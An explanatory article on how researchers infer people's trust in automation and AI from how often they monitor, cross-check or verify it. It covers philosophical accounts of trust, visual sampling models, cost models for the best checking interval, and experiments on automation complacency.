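# Monitoring, cross-checking and verification as inverse measures of trust in automation and AI

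## Why would less checking mean more trust?

Trust in automation is a topic in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Research on it began with pilots and control-room operators and now includes doctors who use diagnostic software and office workers who use chatbots. Researchers can't observe trust directly, so they often infer it from how often a person checks the machine, taking less checking as a sign of more trust. By this inverse measure, someone who rarely looks at the autopilot's instruments, or never opens the sources under a chatbot's answer, counts as trusting the system.

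A laboratory task illustrates the inference from less checking to more trust. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) had 88 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life support system. When something broke, a red alarm came on, and an automated aid named the fault and offered to manage the repair. The raw data behind the diagnosis (tank levels, flow rates and history graphs) stayed hidden until the operator clicked on them, and each click opened one item for ten seconds. Operators could also press confirm without opening any of it.

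Suppose a student operator confirms the aid's diagnosis of a blocked valve without opening a single reading. The operator may trust the aid. But the students also had to write down the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon that appeared about twice a minute, so a busy operator might skip the readings while still doubting the aid. Or the operator might just want to go home, since the students got the same 70 euros however carefully they checked. This example is simplified, because the operators whose checks Reichenbach and colleagues followed over two hours opened, on average, more than nine-tenths of the readings they needed.

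### Trust, reliance and checking

In most of this research, trust is an attitude. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define it as the attitude that an agent, which can be a machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust requires both conditions. An operator who can see the blocked valve is not uncertain and doesn't need to rely on the aid's diagnosis, while an operator who would lose nothing from a wrong repair is not vulnerable.

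Reliance is the behavior of acting on what a system reports, or letting it act. Lee and See hold that trust guides reliance when people cannot fully understand the automation, because it is too complex or nobody anticipated the situation. Trust does not determine reliance, because people can rely on something they don't trust. In *Trust and Antitrust*, the philosopher Annette Baier (1986) describes customers who no longer trust the local shop after someone has poisoned food on its shelves, but still rely on it because they have nowhere else to buy.

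Checking is any act that seeks evidence on whether a system is working or its output is right. In the spacecraft task, checking and reliance are separate acts, though a lack of checking is easily confused with reliance. An operator checks by opening the readings and relies on the system by pressing confirm, and can do both for the same diagnosis.

Checking itself comes in several forms, and researchers count them differently:

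- **Sampling** is looking repeatedly at a process that runs by itself, as a pilot does with the instruments while the autopilot flies. No particular event prompts the look. The natural measure is looks per minute.
- **Cross-checking** starts from an alarm or recommendation, which the operator compares with other information before acting. Researchers can count how much of the relevant information the operator opened.
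- **Verification** means establishing whether one particular output is correct, for instance by opening the source behind a chatbot's claim or running the code it wrote. Often the measure is simply whether the person did it.

A skipped check means different things depending on whether the person can check again. A pilot who misses one glance can catch the problem with the next, but someone who forwards an unverified report to a client usually gets no second look.

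### Trust as the absence of monitoring

The philosophical case for the inverse reading usually starts with Baier's *Trust and Antitrust*, which describes trusting as letting someone else take care of something you care about, with some discretion over how they do it. A householder who calls a plumber, for example, could not list the permitted ways of clearing the drain without already being a competent plumber. This discretion is useful but makes trust risky, because it lets the trusted person do harm before anyone notices. Watching the plumber all afternoon would reduce that risk, but it would also take back some of the discretion the householder had given.

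Intuitively, people who trust something check it less. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, test this idea on chatbot users and trace it to a 1986 article by Baier. But that article does not make less checking part of the definition of trust, and it describes a husband who sensibly goes on trusting his wife "while increasing his vigilance". Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2023) point out in *How much do you trust me?* that the emphasis on monitoring came later, in a 2013 commentary where Baier wrote that trust involves "economizing on monitoring, supervision, and audits".

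Loi and colleagues developed this idea into a full theory, which they call trust as anti-monitoring. Person X relies on Y to reach a goal, believes that success has a probability *p* greater than zero, and may invest an amount *m* in monitoring Y. Their example is a supervisor who spends three hours a week with a doctoral student, time that can be priced using the supervisor's salary. The intensity of X's trust depends on the probability of success, how much success is worth, and how much monitoring X plans to do. If the first two stay the same, the more monitoring X plans, the less X trusts Y. Monitoring here includes stepping in to correct things as well as checking.

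Loi and colleagues tie trust to monitoring, rather than treating it as just a high estimate of *p*, by drawing on the philosopher Arnon Keren, who argues that a reason to trust someone is also a reason against monitoring them. The link is also practical, since a manager who trusts a colleague's stock count but still recounts the whole warehouse gains nothing from the trust.

Some philosophers object that none of this can apply to machines. On many accounts, trust requires the possibility of betrayal, and without it there is only reliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* illustrates the distinction with a broken alarm clock, which disappoints its owner but does not betray anyone. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (2026), on clinicians and medical algorithms, accepts that an algorithm has no commitments to break, but argues that people can still trust it in a thinner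 sense, by relying on it and monitoring it less. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes a similar "predictive" trust, which is reliance plus a belief that the trusted party will do what it is relied on to do. Automation researchers mean roughly this by trust, so the dispute is largely about how to use the word.

A more serious difficulty is that the two definitions support the inverse reading in different ways. Loi and colleagues include planned monitoring in their definition of trust, so less of it means more trust partly by definition. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, so whether people who trust more check less is a question of fact, and the answer could be no. An experiment can test the inference only under the second kind of definition.

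### Can one trust and still verify?

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case that seems to favor anti-monitoring. You trust someone to drive your car straight home, but then secretly follow them the whole way. Even if you felt trust when you handed over the keys, you no longer seem to trust them while you're following them.

But following a car for an entire journey is an extreme form of checking. The same article accepts that negligible monitoring leaves trust intact, and that a parent can buy extra insurance before lending a teenager the car without trusting the teenager any less. Insurance limits the damage from a crash but doesn't reveal whether the teenager is driving well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, trust declines with monitoring, though "perhaps" only after a certain threshold. Nobody seems to have worked out where that threshold lies.

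An influential definition from organizational research further complicates the link between less checking and more trust. Mayer and colleagues (1995), whom Loi and colleagues quote, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". By that definition, trust doesn't depend on whether a person is able to check. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, goes further and argues from a survey of chatbot users that verification is routine and compatible with trusting the chatbot.

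The reply is that trust comes in degrees. Loi and colleagues stress that "economizing" on monitoring means doing less of it, not giving it up. This is a good reply, but it leaves a much more modest claim, that the same person, facing the same task with the same amount at stake, should check less when they trust more. Someone who checks a lot does not necessarily have little trust. A pilot who runs through the full checklist before every flight may have complete confidence in the aircraft.

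Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, apply this idea to physicians who use a medical AI system. They sort cases by whether the physician has a well-founded belief that the system is trustworthy and by how much the physician monitors it.

| | Little monitoring | Much monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| **Well-founded belief in the system** | A trained physician who has used it often and knows its error patterns | A careful physician who thinks it trustworthy so long as someone supervises it |
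| **No well-founded belief** | An enthusiast who goes by colleagues' casual praise or a pleasant interface | A newcomer who has never used it |

A researcher can tell from a record of the physicians' checks how often each one checks the system, but not why. The careful physician and the newcomer would have much the same record, although the careful physician believes in the system and the newcomer has no opinion of it yet. The trained physician and the enthusiast would also look alike, even though only the trained physician has good grounds for leaving the system alone.

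### From an attitude to a recorded click

Written out in full, the inference is a chain of four links:

trust → perceived chance of error → decision to check → recorded check

The more a person trusts a system, the less likely they think it is to be wrong. Checking then seems less worthwhile, so the person decides not to check, and the log shows one fewer click. The researcher infers trust by reasoning backward from the log. This works only if each step follows closely from the one before and nothing else affects it.

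*Risk and Trust* (2012), a handbook chapter, describes one family of theories that treats trust as a kind of risk assessment. If those theories are right, an operator's trust in an aid should closely match how likely the operator thinks it is to err. In a second family, people rely on others willingly, for habitual, social or moral reasons, instead of calculating the risk. Baier, in the lecture *Trust*, describes trust as a mixture of belief, feeling and will. So an operator could feel comfortable with an aid and still think that it gets one diagnosis in ten wrong. The spacecraft task could produce a similar difference, because the experimenters told every student that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect. This gave students a reason to expect errors however they felt about the aid.

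Whether operators check a diagnosis depends on more than how likely they think an error is. Two operators may both think there is a 5% chance that the diagnosis is wrong, but if one has a quiet minute and the other has a second alarm going off, they may well decide differently for reasons unrelated to trust. The decision also depends on the effort a check takes, the damage an error would do, and the operator's instructions. Reichenbach and colleagues warned their students always to cross-check before confirming, so a student who trusted the aid completely might still have opened every reading out of obedience. Ferrario and Loi consider the reverse case, in which a physician has good reason to believe in a medical AI system and would like to test its outputs anyway, but is not free to do so. The record would contain no checks, but Ferrario and Loi don't count this as trust in their full sense,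 because the physician's belief is not what stopped the checking.

**The decision to check and the recorded check.** This would seem to be the safest step, since a click is a click. But at the end of the spacecraft session the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 11 of the 88 students followed it. Six of them had left some of the necessary readings unopened. The other five had opened everything they needed to see that the aid was wrong. When Reichenbach and colleagues questioned these five straight afterwards, four could not correctly recall what they had looked at. Three said that the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, when the reading they had opened was much lower. Going by the log, all four were model checkers. (The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid, confirmed anyway, and could not give a clear reason.)

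Of the 77 students who caught the error, only four had trouble recalling what they had checked, so bad memory alone is an unlikely explanation. However, four is a very small number, and forgetting a reading is not quite the same as never having taken it in. The click record can also undercount checking, because someone who compares the diagnosis with a value they remember from a minute ago has checked it without clicking.

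### Why not just ask people?

Reichenbach and colleagues also used a questionnaire, asking the students to rate the aid's trustworthiness on a ten-point scale before each half-hour block and again at the end. Each block contained about five faults, so one rating covered about five diagnoses, while the log had a separate entry for each. Asking more often would have interrupted the task. It might also have changed what the students did next, since a person who has just considered whether the aid deserves trust may examine it more closely.

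Self-reports can also be inaccurate. The four students who misremembered their own readings give us reason to doubt what people say about how well they checked, but their errors tell us little about whether people can report their own trust. The bigger problem with trust ratings may be the word itself. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (2025), a review, cites a compilation of more than 300 formulations of what trust is, and finds that researchers treat it variously as a willingness, a belief, a feeling or a behavior. If specialists differ this much, two students who both circle a seven may have rated different things. Recording whether students open a gauge avoids this problem because they don't have to interpret the word "trust" to do it.

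Checking also takes some effort, unlike circling a number on a questionnaire, and a computer can log it without interrupting the operator. Ferrario and Loi present measurability as an advantage of their theory, since a researcher who accepts it can quantify trust by measuring monitoring. That figure might not match a questionnaire score. Studies have reached different conclusions about whether explaining an AI system's answers makes people trust it more, and Ding and colleagues suspect this is partly because some researchers used questionnaires while others observed behavior.

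## How often should a well-informed operator check?

Even an operator who knows exactly how often a machine fails, how serious a failure would be and how long a check takes must still decide how often to check. Engineers and psychologists have modeled that decision for decades, mostly for cockpits and control rooms. Their models are useful here because a record of someone's checks is hard to interpret without some idea of how many checks were warranted.

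An early study of pilots shows why it is hard to say how often an operator should check an instrument. In 1950 the psychologist Paul Fitts and colleagues studied where 40 pilots looked while landing, and took the number of looks per second at an instrument as a measure of its importance. Neville Moray later suggested that the pilots may instead have looked most at whichever pointers moved fastest (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, 2018). Nobody could tell which explanation was right, because Fitts and colleagues had not recorded how the pointers moved.

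### Fast dials need more looks

Moray drew on work by the psychologist John Senders, who had asked how often a person must look at a moving pointer to keep track of it. If a pointer swings back and forth once every ten seconds, someone who looks exactly once every ten seconds will always find it in the same place and may think it is standing still. Following it takes at least two looks every ten seconds.

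Real pointers move less regularly, but any such movement is mathematically a sum of steady swings at different speeds. The frequency of the fastest swing is the signal's bandwidth, W. By the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, an observer must look at least 2W times a second to reconstruct the whole movement. This works out to a look about every six seconds for a dial with a bandwidth of 0.08 cycles per second, and more than one look every second at 0.64 cycles per second.

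Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, used this rule to estimate the workload of a whole panel. They assumed that a look takes longer when the operator has to read the dial more precisely. Multiplying looks per second by seconds per look gives the share of the operator's time that one dial takes up. A dial that needs one 0.4-second look every second takes 40% of the operator's time, so three such dials would take 120%. An operator with all three will leave some of them unwatched for too long, however little they trust the equipment.

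Senders tested the 2W rule on five students, who watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. The number of looks rose almost linearly with bandwidth (W), with a slope of 2.44, somewhat steeper than the predicted 2. But when five other students watched six dials, the slope was only 0.61. These students looked too rarely at the fast dials and too often at the slow ones.

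The bandwidths on each panel add up to the same total, so in theory both panels call for 2.4 looks a second. Senders thought people might forget where the slow pointers were and look again to refresh their memory. He also thought they might read a pointer's speed along with its position, which would cut the necessary looks from 2W to W. Eisma and colleagues point out that reading the speed can't explain why the two panels gave such different slopes.

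The task also differed from the one the theory describes, because the students only had to notice when a pointer crossed a limit, not reconstruct the signal. Senders and colleagues call this "check-reading" and thought it was what most real observers do. They thought the students' looks still followed bandwidth because every signal in the first experiment varied by the same amount and had equally distant limits. With unequal limits, looks should no longer be proportional to bandwidth, because an operator has little reason to keep looking at a fast pointer that never goes near its limit.

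### Looking where something is happening

Senders could not synchronize his records of eye movements and pointer positions, so he couldn't tell whether people looked at a dial because its pointer usually moved fast or because of what the pointer was doing at that moment. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter had synchronized data that let them distinguish the two. They showed 86 university students seven 90-second videos of six moving dials, with the same bandwidths as Senders's second panel, and tracked their eyes 2,000 times a second. The students pressed the spacebar whenever a pointer crossed a dashed line.

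On average, the results were very close to the old ones. Looks rose with bandwidth at a slope of 0.61W in the first video, which increased gradually to 0.68W by the last. This is surprising because the new participants had only 20 seconds of practice with a single dial. Senders believed that his theory applied only to skilled observers who had learned how each dial behaved, and he gave his own participants at least ten hours of training.

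The students apparently didn't need to learn the bandwidths, because they could respond to what the dials were doing. They were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was at the line as when it was 45 degrees away. Speed also drew their attention. When a normally slow dial happened to move at about 40 degrees a second, they looked at it about as much as at the fast dials. Eisma and colleagues call this conditional sampling, meaning that the chance of a look depends on the dial's current state. It is a sensible way to watch a panel, since a pointer that is far from its limit and barely moving can be checked later.

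The layout of the dials also affected how often students looked at them, which is harder to justify. In one video, the fastest dial was in the top middle position and the slowest was in the bottom right corner. In another, the two were swapped. Students looked at the slowest dial 0.13 times a second in the corner and 0.25 times a second in the middle, while looks at the fastest dial fell from 0.55 to 0.43 times a second. If looks measured distrust, this would mean that students distrusted the slowest dial nearly twice as much when it was in the middle. Eisma and colleagues attribute the difference to effort, since people avoid long eye movements. However, the trend across all seven layouts was somewhat uneven, and the flattest slope came from a fairly difficult layout rather than the hardest one.

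None of this shows how often people *should* look. The students caught only about half of the crossings, and fewer than a third of those on the slowest dial.

In a follow-up, *Expectancy or Salience*, Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023) repeated the dial task with a window that followed the viewer's gaze and blocked peripheral vision. They found that people without peripheral vision no longer spread their attention effectively over the dials, and concluded that salience (how much something stands out) drives attention in this task more than learned expectations about the dials do.

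Peripheral vision makes it harder to infer trust from eye movements. A look triggered by motion at the edge of vision may have little to do with what the person believes about the equipment. Peripheral vision can also make a direct look unnecessary. In a pilot test with larger dials and clearer limits, Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter found that one participant could do the task satisfactorily while staring at the center of the screen, so an eye tracker would have recorded almost no checks of the dials.

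Christopher Wickens and colleagues combine these influences in their widely used SEEV model. In the model, the chance that someone looks at an area depends on its *salience*, the *effort* of looking there, the *expectancy* that something will change there, and the *value* of noticing it. Trust would affect looking mainly through expectancy, because a person who trusts a system expects few problems from it.

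### Putting a price on a look

The 2W rule doesn't account for the penalties of looking or of missing a problem. A pointer for the cabin lights gets as many looks as one for fuel pressure if both move equally fast. Senders and colleagues already recognized this gap. They suggested that the penalty for looking and the penalty for letting a value drift out of bounds together set a threshold, and that the observer looks when the probability of trouble rises above it.

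In 1966 Jaime Carbonell modeled an operator who can look at only one instrument at a time. The risk on each instrument is the probability that it will cross a limit multiplied by the harm that would result. This risk grows with the time since the operator last looked, and the best policy is always to look at the instrument with the highest risk. The drawback of each look is the combined risk on all the other instruments, which go unchecked in the meantime.

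*On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (Sheridan, 1970) gives a method for working out how long the supervisor of a process should wait between looks. The supervisor resets the controls after each look, using the best information available, and wants the highest payoff over time. In the method, called Bayesian preposterior analysis, the supervisor lists what a look might show before taking it, works out the best response to each possibility, and averages the payoffs, weighted by probability. The look is worthwhile if that average exceeds the payoff from carrying on without looking by more than the cost of the look. There is little to gain from looking again right away, but the value of a fresh look rises as the information goes out of date.

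People don't follow such a policy very closely. In an experiment in Sheridan and Rouse's *Supervisory sampling and control* (1972), participants predicted a randomly varying signal and paid for each sample and for the size of their errors. They tended not to choose long intervals between samples even when the best strategy required them, so they paid for samples they would have done better without. Some people may just be uncomfortable with not looking. Distrust is an unlikely explanation, since participants were predicting a random signal, not judging an automated aid.

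Sheridan and Rouse also worked out which costs and signal properties would have made each participant's behavior closest to optimal, and compared these with the real ones. Researchers who infer trust from a log of checks do something similar, but they usually solve for only the perceived chance of error and take the rest as given.

### The best interval between checks

A simple model shows what else determines how often to check. Suppose an unattended machine fails silently and at random, at an average rate of λ (lambda) failures per hour. Each hour of undetected failure causes a loss of L. An operator checks every T hours, at a cost of c per check, and always spots a failure and fixes it at once.

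Checking costs c/T per hour. A failure that occurs right after a check goes unnoticed for almost T hours, and one that occurs just before the next check goes unnoticed for almost no time. The average is T/2, so each failure costs LT/2. With λ failures an hour, that comes to λLT/2 per hour. Adding the two gives:

cost per hour = c/T + λLT/2

(This treats failures as rare enough that two seldom fall between the same pair of checks.) Longer intervals make the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest where its derivative is zero, which is where −c/T² + λL/2 = 0. Solving for T gives the best interval:

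T* = √(2c/(λL))

If a check costs 1 unit, an undetected failure costs 10 units per hour, and failures occur at a rate of 0.02 per hour (one every 50 hours on average), the best interval between checks is T* = √(2/0.2) = √10, or about 3.2 hours.

| Hours between checks | Cost of checking per hour | Expected loss per hour | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
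| 3.2 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

The total changes slowly near the best interval. Whether an operator checks every two hours or every five, the total is only about 11% above the minimum. The first operator checks two and a half times as often as the second, yet both could hold the same opinion of the machine. So a modest difference in how often two people check is weak evidence of a difference in trust.

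Now make the machine four times more reliable, so that λ falls to 0.005. The best interval becomes √(2/0.05), or about 6.3 hours. Failures have become four times rarer, but the best rate of checking has only halved, because it depends on the square root of the failure rate. A manager who expected checks to fall in step with failures would see the operator checking twice as often as expected and might suspect distrust, when the operator has in fact adjusted perfectly. (Not every model has this property: in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is.)

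With reliability unchanged (λ = 0.02), the best interval also doubles from 3.2 to 6.3 hours when either the burden of each check (c) quadruples or the loss per hour (L) falls to a quarter. An operator who goes from checking every 3.2 hours to every 6.3 hours may therefore consider the machine more reliable than before, or may have been given a second machine to look after. A researcher can infer the operator's estimate of λ from the interval only by knowing c and L as the operator sees them.

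Alarms complicate the inference further. Suppose an alarm immediately reports nine out of ten of the machine's failures. The rate of failures that only a check would catch then drops from 0.02 to 0.002, and the best interval between checks rises to ten hours. The operator now checks about a third as often without trusting the machine any more than before, since any extra trust is in the alarm.

### Checking a single answer

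The interval rule suits a process that keeps running. Someone who has just received a diagnosis or a chatbot's answer must instead decide whether to check that one output before using it.

Let p be the chance, in the user's opinion, that the output is wrong, and d the chance that a check would catch the error. L now stands for the whole loss from an undetected error, instead of a loss per hour, and c is still the cost of a check. Using the output unchecked costs pL on average. Checking it first costs c, plus p(1 − d)L for errors that slip through anyway. Checking is cheaper when:

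p × d × L > c

An office worker whose time is worth $40 an hour gets a figure for a report from a chatbot. A wrong figure would cost $100 to correct later. Opening the source takes six minutes, or $4 of the worker's time, and would catch an existing error 80% of the time. If p is the worker's estimate of the chance that the figure is wrong, the check is worthwhile when p × 0.8 × $100 is more than $4, so the worker should check if p is above 5%. If the source takes only three minutes to read, the threshold falls to 2.5%. If the check takes six minutes but a wrong figure would cost $1,000, the threshold is 0.5%.

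The decision to check is all or nothing. If workers check whenever they think the chance of error is above 5%, one who estimates 6% and one who estimates 60% will both open the source, while one who estimates 4% won't. A log of checks would group the first two together, although the worker at 6% is much closer in opinion to the one at 4%. A researcher could recover more detail by watching the same person over many outputs with different stakes and finding the point at which they start to check.

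APoor check is less worth making on a single output. If reading the source would catch only one error in ten, the office worker should check only when they put the chance of error above 40%. A running process, however, should be checked more often when the checks are poor, because a failure that escapes one check can still be caught at the next. In the earlier example of a running process, if each check caught half of the failures present, and misses were independent, a failure would last one and a half intervals on average, and the best interval would shrink from 3.2 hours to 1.8.

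Perceived reliability is therefore one of several inputs to a decision to check, and the others can outweigh it, so a person who considers a tool more reliable may still be more likely to check it. Suppose a lawyer thinks a research tool is wrong 1% of the time. An undetected error would cost $10,000, and a $20 check would catch 80% of errors. The check prevents $80 of losses on average, so the lawyer makes it. A student thinks the same tool is wrong 20% of the time but uses it only for private notes, where an error would cost the equivalent of $20. A check that also caught 80% of errors would save the student $3.20 on average but take $5 worth of effort, so the student doesn't make it.

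Under these rules, less checking still indicates more trust if everything except p stays the same. Experiments can test this by giving the same people the same task at the same stakes with aids of different reliability.

### What the formulas leave out

Both rules assume that the operator has a definite estimate of how often the system fails. Operators are often unsure, and the interval rule does not account for this uncertainty. Suppose one operator is confident that λ is 0.02, while another thinks it is equally likely to be 0.002 or 0.038. The average is 0.02 for both. Since the expected loss depends only on the average of λ, the best fixed interval is 3.2 hours for both operators, even though most people would say that the first knows the machine and the second is guessing.

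A check can also teach the user about the system, so it may be worth doing even when it isn't justified under the single-output rule. Suppose a check costs the office worker $4 and the chatbot is new. The worker thinks there is a 90% chance that it is a good tool, wrong 1% of the time, and a 10% chance that it is a bad one, wrong 25% of the time. The average chance of error is 3.4%, below the 5% threshold. A worker who followed the rule strictly would therefore skip every check and never find out which tool they had.

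Now suppose the worker expects to use 200 such answers and checks the first 20, at a cost of $80. If the tool is bad, those checks have a 99% chance of exposing at least one error. The worker can then check the remaining 180 answers, saving a net $16 on each, or $2,880 altogether. Even if the tool has only a 10% chance of being bad, the expected saving is about $285, far more than the $80. This estimate is rough, because a good tool might also make an early error and cause some needless checking, but the margin is wide.

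This learning value shrinks as the user gains experience and as fewer future answers depend on it. A sensible newcomer will therefore check a lot at first and then less over time. Their log of checks would look like that of someone who started out suspicious and slowly came to trust the tool, even if the newcomer thought from the first day that it was probably good.

The interval rule also assumes a constant failure rate, but real failure rates are rarely constant. A machine may be more likely to fail just after a repair, and a chatbot may be dependable on common topics and poor on obscure ones. A well-informed user would concentrate their checks where errors are likely, much as the students in the dial experiment looked at pointers close to the line. A weekly count of checks would not distinguish this user from one who checked the same number of outputs at random.

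## When is rare checking complacency?

An operator who rarely checks a reliable machine may be checking it as often as they should. Researchers call it complacency when the operator should have checked more. Aviation safety staff were using the word in the 1970s, and NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects incident reports, defined it partly as "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". The main difficulty is the word "unjustified", because an experimenter who sees an operator miss a failure still has to show that the operator should have been looking.

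### The 1993 experiment

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people run a flight simulation on a personal computer. Participants used a joystick to keep a target centered and pumped fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level, while the computer monitored a set of gauges. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in detail what appears to be the first of the 1993 paper's two experiments, which had 24 participants.

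Sixteen times every ten minutes, the pointer on one of four gauges moved off center. Usually the computer detected the fault, lit a red warning and corrected it within four seconds. When the computer missed the fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the shifted pointer and press a key before the fault disappeared by itself. The experimenters told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel, but also to supervise the automation, which was not completely reliable.

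For one group, the automation's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of every 16 faults (87.5%) for half of these people and 9 of every 16 (56.25%) for the other half. For the second group, its reliability switched between these two levels every ten minutes. Parasuraman and colleagues expected constant reliability to cause complacency. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people who repeatedly encounter a device in the same way form a fixed opinion of it too early.

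The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but in every later block the group with variable reliability caught significantly more of the failures. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate for the constant group stayed low. When the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but didn't catch up.

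Parasuraman and colleagues could rule out several other explanations. Both groups had been equally good at spotting faults by hand, and they responded equally fast. The variable group's joystick and fuel scores were not significantly worse, so it did not seem to be monitoring better by flying worse. In the second experiment, the gauges were the only task, and people caught failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied, so the shifted pointers were evidently easy enough to see. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that constant reliability had made people complacent, and presented this as the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance.

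One result doesn't fit this conclusion well. Among participants whose aid had constant reliability, those whose aid missed seven faults every ten minutes did no better than those whose aid missed only two. If people stop looking because they assume the automation works, the group with the poor aid should have had much less reason to stop. Parasuraman and colleagues also found this somewhat surprising. A possible explanation is that participants got no sign when they overlooked a fault, since the pointer just went back to normal. Someone who caught two of the poor aid's seven failures would have seen as many failures as someone who caught both of the good aid's failures.

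### A perfect schedule also misses failures

Neville Moray criticized this line of research, first with Toshiyuki Inagaki in 2000 and then alone in 2003, for inferring complacency from missed failures. A missed failure does not prove poor monitoring, because even an operator who samples optimally will miss some.

Suppose that the best schedule, given everything else an operator has to do, is to look at a gauge every 60 seconds, and that a fault stays visible for 15 seconds. The operator will see the fault only if it begins in the 15 seconds before a look. Since it could begin at any moment, the chance of that is 15/60, or 25%. The operator misses the other 75% of faults despite following the schedule to the second. (If the looks average one a minute but come at random times, the figure is slightly worse, at 78%.)

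The same arithmetic applies to the ten-second faults in the flight simulation. If a participant looks at the gauges at regular intervals and notices every shifted pointer, the share of failures caught depends only on the interval:

| Seconds between looks | Share of failures caught |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 12.5 | 80% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 30 | 33% |
| 60 | 17% |

A participant who caught 80% of the failures may have been looking about every 12 seconds, and one who caught a third of them about every 30. The instructions in the 1992 report assigned no penalty to a missed fault and told participants to focus on the other two tasks. A participant who followed them literally could reasonably have looked every 30 seconds. The experiment showed that one group monitored better than the other, but not that the worse group fell below what the task required.

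Moray calls sampling at the best rate "eutactic". Someone who samples less often is complacent, and someone who samples more often is sceptical. To place a person on this scale, a researcher has to record the person's looks directly and work out the best rate for the task.

Researchers who count detections can also mistake luck for vigilance, particularly if there is only one failure to detect. If 20 operators each look once a minute and a single 15-second fault occurs, about five will catch it. A researcher could describe those five as vigilant and the other 15 as complacent, though all 20 checked equally often.

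Moray and Inagaki also worried about blame. *Complacency*, by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their warning that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design". In the flight simulation, for example, the green "OK" light stayed on whenever the automation failed, so a participant who looked only at the light would have seen a signal that everything was fine.

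### Working out the best strategy

In 2004 Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson tried to supply the missing standard for how often people should check automation. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, they gave a penalty score to the way participants divided their attention in a multitask flight simulation with one automated task, to compare it with the best possible strategy.

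This seems odd, because under the interval rule a more reliable machine needs fewer checks. The deadline may explain the difference. The interval rule assumes a fault keeps causing damage until someone finds it, so a late check still helps, but in the 1993 task the fault vanished after ten seconds and a late check found nothing.

A simple calculation, separate from Bagheri and Jamieson's own model, shows how much the deadline matters. Let c be the cost of a look, including the neglect of other tasks, and L the loss from each missed failure. Failures that the automation doesn't catch arrive at a rate of λ per second. An operator who looks every T seconds, where T is at least ten, catches a share 10/T of them. Then:

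cost per second = c/T + λL(1 − 10/T) = λL + (c − 10λL)/T

If 10λL is larger than c, the last term is negative, and the operator does best by setting T to ten seconds, because looking more often would catch nothing extra. If 10λL is smaller than c, the operator does best by never looking. Nothing in between is ever optimal, so a change in reliability affects the best schedule only if it moves 10λL from one side of c to the other.

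The better aid in the 1993 task missed two failures every 600 seconds. Checking every ten seconds meant 60 checks in that time, so it was worthwhile if leaving a failure undetected was worse than making 30 checks. The poorer aid missed seven, which lowered the threshold to about nine checks. If an undetected failure was as bad as making 50 checks, participants should have checked every ten seconds with either aid, and anyone who checked less often because they had the better one was making a mistake.

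Bagheri and Jamieson then applied their model to data from an earlier study. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation did monitor less efficiently, so there was a real shortfall, but their efficiency improved over time. Bagheri and Jamieson considered this inconsistent with complacency, which should get worse as people become used to automation that works. People who are still learning to juggle several tasks would also do badly at first and then improve.

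This is a serious problem for the 1993 conclusion, but it doesn't disprove it. The model scores a participant's whole strategy, and a participant could become more efficient overall while still assuming that the automation would handle the gauges. The standard also depends on how bad the model assumes a missed failure is compared with a look. In the calculation above, if a missed failure were as bad as 20 looks instead of 50, people with the better aid should have ignored the gauges completely.

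### Competition for attention

Supporters of the complacency account replied by giving more weight to attention. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded in their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. This fits the 1993 finding that people monitored the gauges well when they had nothing else to do. They found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not cure it. Attention is also central to their explanation of automation bias, which leads people to follow wrong advice (a commission error) or to overlook a problem that the aid did not report (an omission error).

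The review's working definition incorporates much of Moray's point. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt et al., 2019) draws on it to list what most definitions share: a person is monitoring an automated system, does so less often than some optimal or normative rate, and performs worse as a result. Under this definition, a researcher must be able to say what rate of checking would have been adequate before calling a low rate complacent.

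The definition still has two weaknesses. Performance suffers only if the automation fails, so if two operators never look at their gauges, only the one whose automation fails would count as complacent. The definition also leaves out why an operator rarely checks. An operator who is struggling with the joystick may neglect the gauges without assuming anything about the automation. Merritt and colleagues note that, in practice, researchers have often measured complacency simply as a missed failure or a slow response, the method Moray criticized.

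Eye tracking comes closer to what he asked for. *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) had 96 people monitor displays whose automation was 70%, 85% or 95% reliable. They looked about equally at all three displays, and their detection of failures hardly changed with reliability. If reliable automation made people look away, they should have looked least at the 95% display. Perhaps participants never worked out how reliable each display was. Higher workload did make detection worse, as the attention account predicts.

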